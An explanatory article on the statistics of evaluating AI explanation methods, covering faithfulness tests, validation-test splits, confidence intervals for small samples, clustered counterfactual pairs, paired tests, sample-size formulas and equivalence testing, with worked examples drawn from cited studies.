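# Statistical power and validation-test splitting in small evaluations of explanation methods

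## What is being measured when an explanation method is evaluated?

An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account of what made an AI model give its output. People need these methods because the workings of models are hard to interpret. A modern network turns a text or a row of figures into an answer using millions or billions of learned numbers, none of which is labeled.

Explanations take several forms. A method may rank concepts by their influence on the output (food first, service second). It may return a changed input that would have got a different answer. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a refused loan applicant who learns that an extra $1,000 of income would have secured the loan. Other methods identify a circuit, a small part of the model's internals that performs a particular task. A language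 model can also write out reasons for its answer.

An explanation of a model's output can sound right and still be wrong. Researchers therefore try to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output, and they compare methods by their average score over a set of examples. These sets are often small, from a few dozen examples to a few thousand, which makes it hard to get scores precise enough to tell methods apart and to find spare examples for adjusting the methods beforehand.

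### A restaurant review

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark made from restaurant reviews, starts with a toy example: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." It has an overall rating of four stars. An edited version makes the lobster terrible but leaves the decor and the waiter unchanged, and the rating falls to two. The two texts form a counterfactual pair, which is an input and a version of it changed in one stated respect. The first text, called the source example, can be edited in other ways too (a friendly waiter, a noisy room), so one source example may supply several pairs.

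Now take a classifier that reads a review and outputs a number of stars. Suppose it outputs 4 for the original and 2 for the edited text. Spoiling the lobster moved the output by two stars, and that is a measured fact about the classifier. An explanation method has to estimate the same effect without seeing the classifier's output on the edited text. If method A predicts a drop of 1.5 stars, it is off by half a star. If method B predicts no drop, it is off by two. Average such errors over many pairs and each method has a score. (In the real benchmark the classifier outputs a probability for each of the five star ratings, so the error is a distance between two lists of five numbers, but the idea is the same.)

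The evaluation compares an explanation with the classifier's behaviour, not with the diner's opinion. If the classifier had ignored the lobster and output 4 both times, method B would have been the faithful one, even if its answer seemed implausible to people. Real models do differ from human judgement. When Abraham and colleagues compared reviews with bad and good service, human ratings rose by 0.98 stars on average, while the output of BERT, a small language model trained for the task, rose by 1.42. An explanation that gave 0.98 as the effect on BERT's output would be wrong, even though it matched the human ratings.

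### Three kinds of test

In the restaurant example, an evaluator changes the input, measures how much the output changes, and compares the explanation with that effect.

A prediction test gives an observer the explanation and asks them to predict the model's output on a related input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two heart patients who differ only in age. A language model gives them different diagnoses, so a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should mention age, and an observer who reads it should be better able to predict the second.

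An internal intervention changes parts of the model to test whether the parts named in an explanation are responsible for the behaviour. The usual technique is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes as taking three runs. The first uses the original prompt, and the second uses a modified prompt that lacks the relevant information. The third repeats one of these runs, but takes a single component's activity from the other while the rest of the model runs normally. If the output changes a lot, that component mattered. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that study models from the inside, bases all its evaluations on interventions of this sort.

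These tests measure slightly different things. A prediction test with human observers, for instance, partly measures the observers. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed people curves with a highlighted region and asked them to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would assign. Even when the highlighting was perfectly correct, participants averaged 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using.

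### Settings, and the data used to choose them

Machine learning researchers usually divide their data into splits. They train a model on the training split, choose a method's settings on the validation split, and compute the final score on the test split, which they don't use until the settings are fixed. The names vary. *FaithSteer-BENCH*, discussed below, has a "calibration" split, and *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of models' explanations of their own answers, has "development" and "selection" splits before the test split. In each case, the purpose is to score the method on examples that weren't used to develop it.

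Even an explanation method that involves no training usually needs some examples set aside for validation rather than testing, because someone still has to choose its settings.

LIME, a popular method, needs no training. It makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Someone must still choose how many copies to make and how much weight to give a copy that differs greatly from the original. *o-MEGA* (2025) lists 80 or 90 copies as candidate values, and 450 or 750 for the width that controls the weighting. Prompts are also settings that someone must choose. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of prompting a language model to write counterfactual texts and concentrated on the one that performed best.

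To steer a model is to push its internal activity in a chosen direction, for example to see whether a direction labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" makes the model talk about the bridge. The strength of the push is an especially awkward setting to choose, because too weak a push has no effect and too strong a push makes the output incoherent. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tried 14 strengths on ten instructions for each concept, using five of the instructions to pick the strength and the other five to test it. Its overall scores are averaged across 500 concepts and so draw on a good deal of data, but each choice of strength rests on five instructions. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) is stricter about reuse, choosing one strength for each method on the calibration data and keeping it for every later test.

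A headline score can miss the effect of a method's threshold. RobX suggests changes to an input that are meant to keep working after the model is retrained, and it has a threshold for how stable a suggestion must be. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) ran RobX on a credit dataset with a moderate and a strict threshold. Practically all its suggestions survived under both, but the strict threshold required changes about 43% larger. Survival alone would have given no reason to prefer either threshold.

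### What a test can miss

If two methods score 70% and 74% on the test split, the second may be better, or the split may happen to contain examples that favor it.

The null hypothesis is that no real difference exists and the observed gap is due to chance. A statistical test calculates how likely a gap at least that large would be if the null hypothesis were true. If it would be unlikely enough, researchers reject the null hypothesis and report a difference. Reporting a difference when none exists is a false positive. By convention, researchers usually accept a 5% chance of this error when the null hypothesis is true.

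The opposite mistake is to miss a difference that exists. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size when it exists. The size must be specified because the same study may almost always detect a gap of 20 points but rarely detect a gap of three.

Baer and colleagues divided 200 participants into four groups, whose highlighting overlapped the right region of the curve by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They had planned for 80% power to detect a difference of 8.6 points, which means that if two groups truly differed by that much, a study of this size would detect it about four times in five. The 85% group scored 6.6 points below the 100% group. That gap was too small to be statistically significant, but the data were compatible with anything from a slight gain to a loss of nearly 15 points. Baer and colleagues correctly called the comparison inconclusive. Readers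 often take a nonsignificant result to mean that there is no difference, which would have been a mistake here. Scores in the 100% group also varied more than the plan had assumed, so the comparison had less power than intended.

### Why the datasets are small

More examples would help with all of this. For explanation methods they are unusually expensive.

People have to write the counterfactuals. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), crowdworkers spent roughly five minutes revising each review. Each revision cost $0.65 and each check cost $0.15, for a total of $10,778.14. Abraham and colleagues employed 254 workers, paid $0.25 for each edit, and had five people label every text. They turned 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts, which is large for this field, but only 208 pairs differ in whether the review complains about noise or doesn't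 mention it.

Language models can write the cases, though the resulting datasets are not necessarily large. Toker and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate their texts and got 932 to 1,317 pairs per dataset. Mayne and colleagues paired similar rows from existing tables instead of writing new cases, which gave them 7,000 pairs across seven datasets. Pairing rows works well for patients and bank customers described by a dozen attributes, but it is less clear that it would work well for free text.

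Tests with people require recruiting and paying participants. The power analysis in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) called for 318 participants, and the study recruited 320 at $6.10 each for about 15 minutes. The payments were modest, at under $2,000 in total, but the study had six conditions, so each held only 51 to 54 people after exclusions. Most studies are smaller. A survey of 121 user studies, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), found 81 with fewer than 100 participants. In healthcare, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer. Human studies are also rare. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found them in only 128 of 18,254 papers.

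Internal interventions can take a lot of computing time. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), the number of model runs needed for activation patching grows with the number of examples multiplied by the number of components. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that finding the circuit behind a single query in GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, takes about five hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. At that rate, a hundred queries would take about three weeks on the same chip. Faster methods find a circuit in under ten seconds, but they approximate the effect of each intervention instead of measuring it.

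Finally, many examples that researchers already have turn out not to qualify. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims about what would alter a language model's response, and one of its filters, which drops claims too vague to check, removes between one-third and two-thirds of them. (Its main findings held up on the unfiltered set, so the filter cost data without changing the conclusion.)

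Kostrzewa and Zięba's study, from September 2026, shows how far such rules can shrink a dataset. It compares methods that produce counterfactual explanations, which are changes to a person's or a sample's features that would turn an adverse prediction into a favourable one. Only test rows with an adverse prediction are eligible, because the others need no change. Two of the study's four datasets are small even before this rule is applied.

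| | Breast Cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| All rows | 569 | 768 |
| Training | 284 | 384 |
| Reserved for later model updates | 57 | 76 |
| Validation | 57 | 77 |
| Test | 171 | 231 |
| Eligible test rows, per model | 60–64 | 50–61 |

About one in nine rows of the Breast Cancer data yields an explanation that can be scored. The Diabetes data has 199 more rows but yields fewer cases. Even an eligible case may get no explanation. For example, the APΔS method ran out of time on 9.6% of the Breast Cancer requests.

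The totals in such a study can look much larger than this. Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five models on the Breast Cancer data, giving 312 explained cases, and tested each explanation on 200 altered versions of its model, which makes 62,400 checks for a method that answers every request. But the five models share the same 171 test rows and are all accurate, so they must mostly be flagging the same 60-odd rows. Kostrzewa and Zięba are careful about this and treat the five models, not the individual checks, as their independent repetitions.

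The eligibility rule also limits the validation data. Two of the methods had settings to tune on up to 25 adverse validation rows. If adverse rows are as common in validation as in the test split, the 57 Breast Cancer validation rows contain about 21, which is very few for choosing a setting. Moving another 57 rows from the test split would double that to about 42, but would also cut the eligible test cases from the low sixties to about 42. The settings would probably be better, because the choice would depend less on a few odd cases, but it would be harder to tell which method is better.

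## How uncertain is a score from a small evaluation set?

Suppose an evaluator checks a method's explanations on 50 examples and finds 40 faithful, a score of 80%. Another 50 examples from the same population might have given 74% or 88%. The standard error is the typical distance between such a score and the score on the whole population, and it is easy to calculate for pass/fail results.

### The standard error of a proportion

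Give each example a 1 if the explanation passes the test and a 0 if it fails, and call the pass rate in the whole population p. A single result is 1 with probability p, which puts it 1 − p above the average, or 0 with probability 1 − p, which puts it p below. The average squared distance, known as the variance, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent results add up, so the number of passes among n examples has variance np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root gives

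standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

When n is large, scores from repeated samples follow a bell-shaped normal curve (this is the central limit theorem), and 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. Nobody knows p, so researchers put the observed score in its place and report the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% confidence interval. For a score of 80%:

| Examples | Standard error | 95% margin |
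|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | ±11.1 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | ±5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points |

A method that scores 80% on 50 examples could easily have a true score of 70% or 90%. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many, and losing a few widens it only slightly. If Kostrzewa and Zięba moved a third of their eligible Breast Cancer test cases to the validation split, the margin at a score of 80% would grow from 10 percentage points to 12.

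The n in the formula counts only the examples that enter the score. Anglin (2026) notes in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that the margin of error for recall, the share of true cases that a classifier finds, depends on the number of true cases, not on the total number of labelled texts. Anglin calculates that if the true score is 80%, a margin of 10 points requires 61 cases, 5 points requires 245, and 2.5 points requires 983.

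Many faithfulness scores are averages of per-example scores, such as the distance between the predicted and measured effects. The standard error is the standard deviation of the per-example scores divided by √n. The standard deviation has to be estimated from the data, because the average alone doesn't determine how much the scores vary.

### When the normal approximation fails

The usual interval is unreliable when nearly every explanation passes. If 30 of 30 pass, the observed score is 100%, p(1 − p) is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 30 examples can't establish that a method never fails. With 29 passes, the interval runs from 90% to 103%, although a score can't exceed 100%.

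The trouble comes from calculating the standard error at the observed score. Three other intervals avoid this.

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, doesn't use the normal curve. It excludes every true pass rate that would give a result at least this high, or at least this low, with a probability under 2.5%. If the true rate were 85%, the chance of 30 passes in a row would be 0.85³⁰, which is under 1%, so the interval excludes 85%. It includes 90%, where the chance would be about 4%. The lower limit is 88.4%, the rate at which p³⁰ = 0.025. Because passes come in whole numbers, the calculation can rarely hit 2.5% exactly. The method keeps the probability of error on each side at or below 2.5%, which makes the interval somewhat wider than necessary.

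The Wilson interval keeps the normal curve but calculates the standard error separately for each candidate p. A candidate stays in if the observed score lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors. Writing p̂ for the observed score and z for 1.96, the limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Anglin explains that the centre of this interval is roughly the score after adding two imaginary passes and two imaginary failures. These four extra results matter a lot when n is 30 but hardly at all when n is 1,000.

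A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each true rate was before the data came in. With a uniform prior, where all rates from 0 to 100% are equally plausible, s passes and f failures give a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution over the true rate. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this particular interval. Confidence intervals don't have this meaning, though people often read them that way.

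| 95% interval | 24 of 30 pass | 30 of 30 pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 65.7–94.3% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 62.7–90.5% | 88.6–100% |
| Exact | 61.4–92.3% | 88.4–100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 62.5–90.4% | 88.8–99.9% |

The three alternatives nearly agree, even at 30 out of 30, so choosing among them matters much less than avoiding the normal approximation.

### How often the intervals contain the true value

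A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The actual rate is called its coverage, and researchers can measure it in simulations, where the true value is known.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with smaller datasets they did so even less often. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their target even on the small datasets.

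The bootstrap also did badly. It resamples the dataset with replacement, here 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores as the interval. Researchers often use it when they doubt the normal approximation, but it can only reuse results already in the sample. If all thirty items passed, every resample also contains thirty passes, so the interval again has zero width.

This simulation favours the Bayesian intervals because it drew accuracies uniformly, which matches their uniform prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with accuracies clustered around the middle, near the top or near the bottom. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small datasets, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem shrank fairly quickly as the datasets grew.

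A larger set of simulations appeared in September 2026. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, introduces evalstats, a software package that selects a statistical method according to the size and type of the data. Arawjo tested the candidates on synthetic data and on small samples from real benchmark results. For pass/fail scores, coverage was as follows:

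| Interval and data | n=15 | n=30 | n=50 | n=100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, synthetic | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Bootstrap, synthetic | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Wilson, synthetic | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Normal, real | 85% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Bootstrap, real | 86% | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| Wilson, real | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The synthetic figures look alarming partly because seven of the twelve pass rates behind them were at most 10% or at least 90%. If the true rate is 98%, a sample of 15 contains no failures 74% of the time, and every such sample produces a zero-width normal or bootstrap interval that misses the true rate. On the real results, the normal and bootstrap intervals were about right by n=100. The textbook formula carries little risk for a method that passes 60% of 100 examples. But high scores on few examples are common in this field, and the Wilson interval takes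 no extra work.

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores. For other scores with a fixed range, Arawjo recommends stretching the scale so that it has no end points, calculating an interval from the t-distribution (which is similar to the normal curve but wider for small samples), and converting the interval back to the original scale. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 examples. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, worked on numerical scores but gave wider intervals than necessary.

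Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about a single pass/fail score, but not about how to compare two systems that answer the same questions. For that case, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, while Arawjo prefers an older formula by Bonett and Price, which had better coverage in the worst simulated case (92% against 89%) and ran much faster. They disagree partly because Bowyer and colleagues judged methods by average coverage over many true accuracies, while Arawjo also gave weight to the worst case.

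They also differ on minimum sizes. The evalstats package reports no statistics below 15 examples. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a size at which methods become safe or unsafe, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for as few as three attempts at a task. Three passes in three attempts give an interval from 44% to 100%. That interval may be valid, but it gives almost no information, so a minimum of around 15 examples seems a sensible precaution, though the exact number is a matter of judgement.

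### Several pairs from one source example

All these calculations assume that the examples are independent, but counterfactual pairs often aren't. For example, a sarcastic sentence in a restaurant review may cause an explanation method to fail on every pair made from that review, whether the edit changes the food, the service or the noise level. Four pairs from that review would then carry less information than four pairs from four different reviews.

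The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the results within a source are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between sources. It ranges from 0, where two pairs from the same review are no more alike than two pairs from different reviews, to 1, where every pair from a review gives the same result.

The cost follows from the same addition of variances as before. Let each of m pairs from one source have variance σ². Their sum now contains the m variances and also m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², one for every ordered combination of two pairs. The total is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ], compared with mσ² for independent pairs. The extra factor,

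1 + (m − 1)ρ,

is called the design effect. Dividing the number of pairs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent pairs that would be equally informative.

If 400 pairs come from 100 reviews, four from each, and ρ = 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2, and the effective size is about 182 independent pairs. At a score of 80%, the normal margin grows from 3.9 points to 5.8. Writing more edits of the same 100 reviews would help little. Eight pairs per review would double the dataset to 800 pairs but raise the effective size only to about 211, and it could never exceed 250 (the number of reviews divided by ρ), however many edits were added. With 200 reviews and four pairs each, the effective size would be about 364.

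Anglin corrects the interval by using the effective sample size in place of n in the Wilson formula. A second adjustment reduces the effective sample size further to account for the number of sources, because a few sources give a poor estimate of how much sources vary. With 100 sources, it reduces the effective sample size from 182 to about 177, but with ten sources it would remove a quarter. In Anglin's simulations with 20 writers and about 30 texts per writer, a close relative of the Wilson interval had 93.0% coverage with the first adjustment alone and 94.7% with both.

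In November 2026, Qiu's *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* measured the effect on real results. One dataset was GSM-Symbolic, which contains school mathematics problems made from templates by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how a small model's score varied from draw to draw. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

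About three quarters of the variance in these results came from differences between templates. Tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI systems on software repairs, were far less alike, with ρ around 0.04. Still, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random, because the effect of even a small correlation grows with the number of tasks per repository, which was 20 here.

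Qiu studied correct answers, not explanations, so neither value of ρ applies to counterfactual pairs. But they show how much ρ can matter. With 400 pairs in groups of four, the effective size would be about 357 if ρ = 0.04 and 124 if ρ = 0.74. An evaluator can't guess which value is closer and needs to estimate ρ from per-example results.

If the evaluation set has many sources, its own results can supply the estimate. A common alternative is to bootstrap whole sources, so that all pairs from a review are included or left out together. This works poorly with few sources. Qiu found that its coverage was 85% with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and zero with one, since differences between sources can't be estimated from a single source. Estimating ρ from separate data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect gave better coverage, 93% with ten templates.

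Qiu advises using at least 15 sources for that estimate and keeping them separate from the evaluation's sources. In Qiu's first attempt, the two sets shared no templates, but many of their templates came from the same original questions. A cleaner split left the main result unchanged but showed that the correction worked less well than it had seemed for a harder measure, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

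### Which variation an error bar covers

A confidence interval calculated from the standard error over examples reflects only how much the score would change with other examples from the same population. The score can also change if someone retrains the model, runs it again or hires different raters.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the different answers a language model can give to the same question. Their variances add up to the total variance. Explanation methods also have prediction noise, because a model can write different reasons each time and LIME makes a new random set of altered inputs on every run.

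If each example has one fresh output, the ordinary standard error already includes both the noise from sampling examples and the noise in predictions. Averaging several outputs per example reduces only the prediction noise. Suppose a method scores 80% on 200 examples, and each kind of noise accounts for half the variance. The standard error is 2.8 points with one output per example and 2.1 with ten, and it never falls below 2.0 however many outputs are averaged. With 2,000 different examples and one output each, it would be 0.9.

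Some researchers rerun the same evaluation several times and use the spread of the total scores as their error bar. Wang points out that this leaves out data noise, so a method that gave identical output every time would have an error bar of zero, even on ten examples. The spread of the totals is also a less precise estimate of prediction noise than one based on the variation within each question. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the within-question estimate had about one five-hundredth of the variance.

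Retraining a model with different seeds, the random numbers that determine its starting point and the order of its training data, can shift the results on many examples at once. The variation among examples in a single trained model can't reveal that shift, which can be measured only by training several models. Wang compared models that differed only in their seeds. Statistically significant differences between their scores appeared more often than expected under the ordinary test on one question-answering benchmark, and less often on another benchmark. An error bar across Kostrzewa and Zięba's five trained models would cover the variation from retraining, but not from the choice of test rows, because all five models shared the same rows.

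When people or AI systems decide whether an explanation passes, the raters add variation to the score. If each example has a different, randomly chosen rater, their disagreements are part of the ordinary per-example variation. If two raters score everything, any leniency they share raises the whole score, and adding examples won't remove it. A single AI judge is the extreme case of this problem. Arawjo found that high agreement with human raters didn't make an AI judge's scores safe for statistical tests, and recommends using human labels on a random subset to estimate and correct the judge's bias.

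| What might have been different | Does a standard error over examples cover it? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Yes, if it allows for shared sources | Variation between source examples |
| Sampled outputs | Yes, if each example has its own independent output | Several outputs per example |
| Training seed | No | Several trained models |
| Raters | Only if raters vary from example to example | Several raters per example |
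| Prompt or other settings | No | Repeat with other reasonable settings |

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports its uncertainty clearly. It computes its intervals by resampling its 225 short scenarios, and states that they cover the choice of scenarios but not the wording of prompts. The author checklist in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) calls for the same information, and for a statement of whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. With five training runs, the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error.

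A study with repetitions at several levels can jointly estimate how much each level contributes to the variation in scores. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends mixed models, which are regressions with a separate term for each kind of variation, and applies them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. An evaluation with 60 examples, one training run and one rater can't support such an analysis, because its data can't show how scores vary between training runs or raters.

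## How many examples are needed to tell two explanation methods apart?

An evaluator runs methods A and B on the same 200 examples. A's explanations pass on 162 of them (81%) and B's on 148 (74%). The 95% intervals from the normal approximation run from 75.6% to 86.4% for A and from 67.9% to 80.1% for B. They overlap, and many readers would conclude that 200 examples can't separate the two methods. But the intervals leave out how the methods did on each example:

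| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 135 | 27 |
| A fails | 13 | 25 |

The methods agree on 160 examples, which add equally to both scores. The seven-point gap comes from the other 40. A does better on 27 of these and B on 13.

### Why pairing helps

A paired comparison analyses the difference between the two methods on each example. The difference is 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if they agree. Its average is d, the gap between the two scores. Its square is 1 when the methods disagree and 0 otherwise, so the average square is q, the share of examples on which they disagree. The variance is q − d², so the standard error of the gap is √((q − d²)/n), or 3.1 points here. Treating the two scores as independent gives 4.2 points, because it doesn't account for both methods tending to pass the same easy examples and fail the same hard ones.

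Pairing helps most when the methods rarely disagree. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with versions that need less compute. If both models score about 50% and disagree on 10% of questions, the variance of the difference in their scores is a fifth of what it would be if the scores were independent. The paper also shows that deleting every question on which the models agree leaves the power unchanged. Examples that both methods pass therefore don't help an evaluator choose between them, but the evaluator still needs those examples to report how faithful each method is.

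### McNemar's test for pass/fail scores

If A and B are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. McNemar's test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that 40 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 27 to 13. The quick version divides the difference by the square root of the total, (27 − 13)/√40 = 2.21, and compares the result with the normal curve, giving a p-value of 2.7%. Comparing the two scores as if they came from different examples gives 9%, which would not be significant.

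An exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities and gives 3.8%. The mid-p test, a compromise, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 2.8%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test was stricter than necessary, with a false-positive rate that never exceeded 3.7% when 5% was allowed. The quick version exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though it never went above 5.4%. The mid-p test never exceeded 5%, which makes it a good default for small evaluations.

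It's easy to run a paired test and then report an interval that ignores the pairing, as *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) may do. The paper uses counterfactual pairs to find influences on language models' decisions that the models don't mention in their reasoning. It detects 52 such influences with a version of McNemar's test, but only 35 have 95% intervals that exclude zero. The intervals come from the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for independent samples, so many are probably too wide.

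### A permutation test for graded scores

For graded scores, such as errors measured in stars, an evaluator can use a paired permutation test, which doesn't assume that the score differences follow a bell curve. If the methods are interchangeable, swapping their labels on any example doesn't affect the distribution of scores, so each difference is as likely to be positive as negative.

Suppose B's error exceeds A's by 1.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2 stars on six reviews, an average of 0.55. Six differences have 64 possible combinations of signs. Four of these give an average at least as far from zero as 0.55, so the p-value is 4/64, or 6.3%. With more examples, a computer tries several thousand random combinations instead of all. When several pairs come from one source review, their signs should flip together.

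### The sample-size formula

To plan a study, an evaluator needs to know how many examples will usually produce a significant result. When the methods are equally good, the standard error of the gap is √(q/n), so a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96√(q/n). When the true difference is d, the observed gaps cluster around d with a standard error of √((q − d²)/n). For 80% of them to clear the threshold, d must lie 0.84 of these standard errors above it:

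d = 1.96√(q/n) + 0.84√((q − d²)/n).

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²))² / d².

Connor published a formula in 1987 for calculating how many examples are needed to compare two methods on the same examples, and Zarathu provides code for it. If the methods disagree on 20% of examples, detecting a five-percentage-point difference between them takes about 626 examples, and a ten-point difference takes 155.

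| True difference | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 40% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,923 | 7,847 |
| 5 points | 312 | 626 | 1,254 |
| 10 points | 77 | 155 | 312 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many examples, while halving the disagreement rate reduces the number needed by about half. Pairing, or testing both methods on the same examples, matters a lot at these sizes. An evaluator who tested the methods on different examples would need nearly 1,100 for each method to tell 80% from 75%.

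For graded scores, the corresponding formula is n = 7.85(s/d)², where s is the standard deviation of the per-example differences and d is the average difference to detect. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 stars, detecting an average difference of 0.1 stars takes about 500 examples.

The disagreement rate has to be estimated. Wang compared language models on many benchmarks and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's score. At a score of 80%, p(1 − p) is 0.16, which implies a disagreement rate of about 16%. Explanation methods may behave differently, especially if the two methods are variants of one technique.

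The same gap can therefore be convincing in one comparison and weak in another. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) tests methods for video question answering. It treats a gain of 3.0 points as more informative than a gain of 3.5 on the same number of questions, because the systems compared for the smaller gain disagreed on far fewer questions. On *PolyRoute*, a 322-item benchmark, the top five systems disagree on only 3.6% of items on average. Even so, *PolyRoute* (2026) calculates that the benchmark can reliably detect only differences of 3.6 points or more at a 1% significance level, and the largest gap among the five is 2.8 points.

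### What goes wrong when power is low

With 100 examples and 20% disagreement, the power to detect a five-point difference is about 20%. Four studies in five would miss it.

With 100 examples, an observed gap must exceed 1.96√(0.2/100), or 8.8 points, to be significant. If the true difference is five points, every significant result, including the fifth study's, overstates it. The following table uses the normal approximation to show what 100 examples would produce for several true differences.

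| True difference | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Significant gaps in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 61% | 12.7 points | almost none |
| 5 points | 20% | 11.2 points | 0.5% |
| 2 points | 7% | 10.7 points | 11% |
| 1 point | 6% | 10.5 points | 26% |

Statistically significant gaps average 11 to 13 points whether the true difference is one point or ten, so their size is little help in estimating the true difference. When the true difference is one point, about a quarter of the significant gaps show the worse method ahead.

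In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call exaggerated estimates magnitude errors and estimates with the wrong sign sign errors. They find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs when it falls below about 10%. They discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for the others. Other research suggests that any true difference is well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a study of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be eight times too large on average.

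Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, objects to this framework. Lakens considers the concept of a sign error incoherent and would rather teach researchers to calculate the smallest gap that could reach significance. Gelman replied that the framework is meant for understanding what happens when people select significant results, and still recommends it. Neither disputes that significant results tend to exaggerate the true gap. Lakens's threshold is also easier to report, and a reader who knows that only gaps above 8.8 points could have been significant will be wary of a reported gap of ten.

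### Showing that two methods are about equal

A nonsignificant result, like the one in Baer and colleagues' study, doesn't show that two methods are equal, but researchers often write as if it did. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and nearly all of them based the claim on a nonsignificant test.

An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter. It then uses two one-sided tests to try to reject two possibilities: that A is better than B by at least the margin, and that B is better than A by at least the margin. If both possibilities are rejected at the 5% level, the methods are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

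Suppose method A leads method B by two points on 100 examples, and the methods disagree on 20 of them. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 9 points, which is too wide to show either a difference or equivalence within five points. At the same rates on 1,000 examples, the interval would run from −0.3 to 4.3 points, and the methods would count as equivalent within five points.

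With a margin of m, Lakens's approach requires about (1.645 + 1.28)²q/m² paired examples for 80% power when the true difference is zero. If q is 20% and the margin is five points, it requires about 685 examples, slightly more than the 626 needed to detect a five-point difference.

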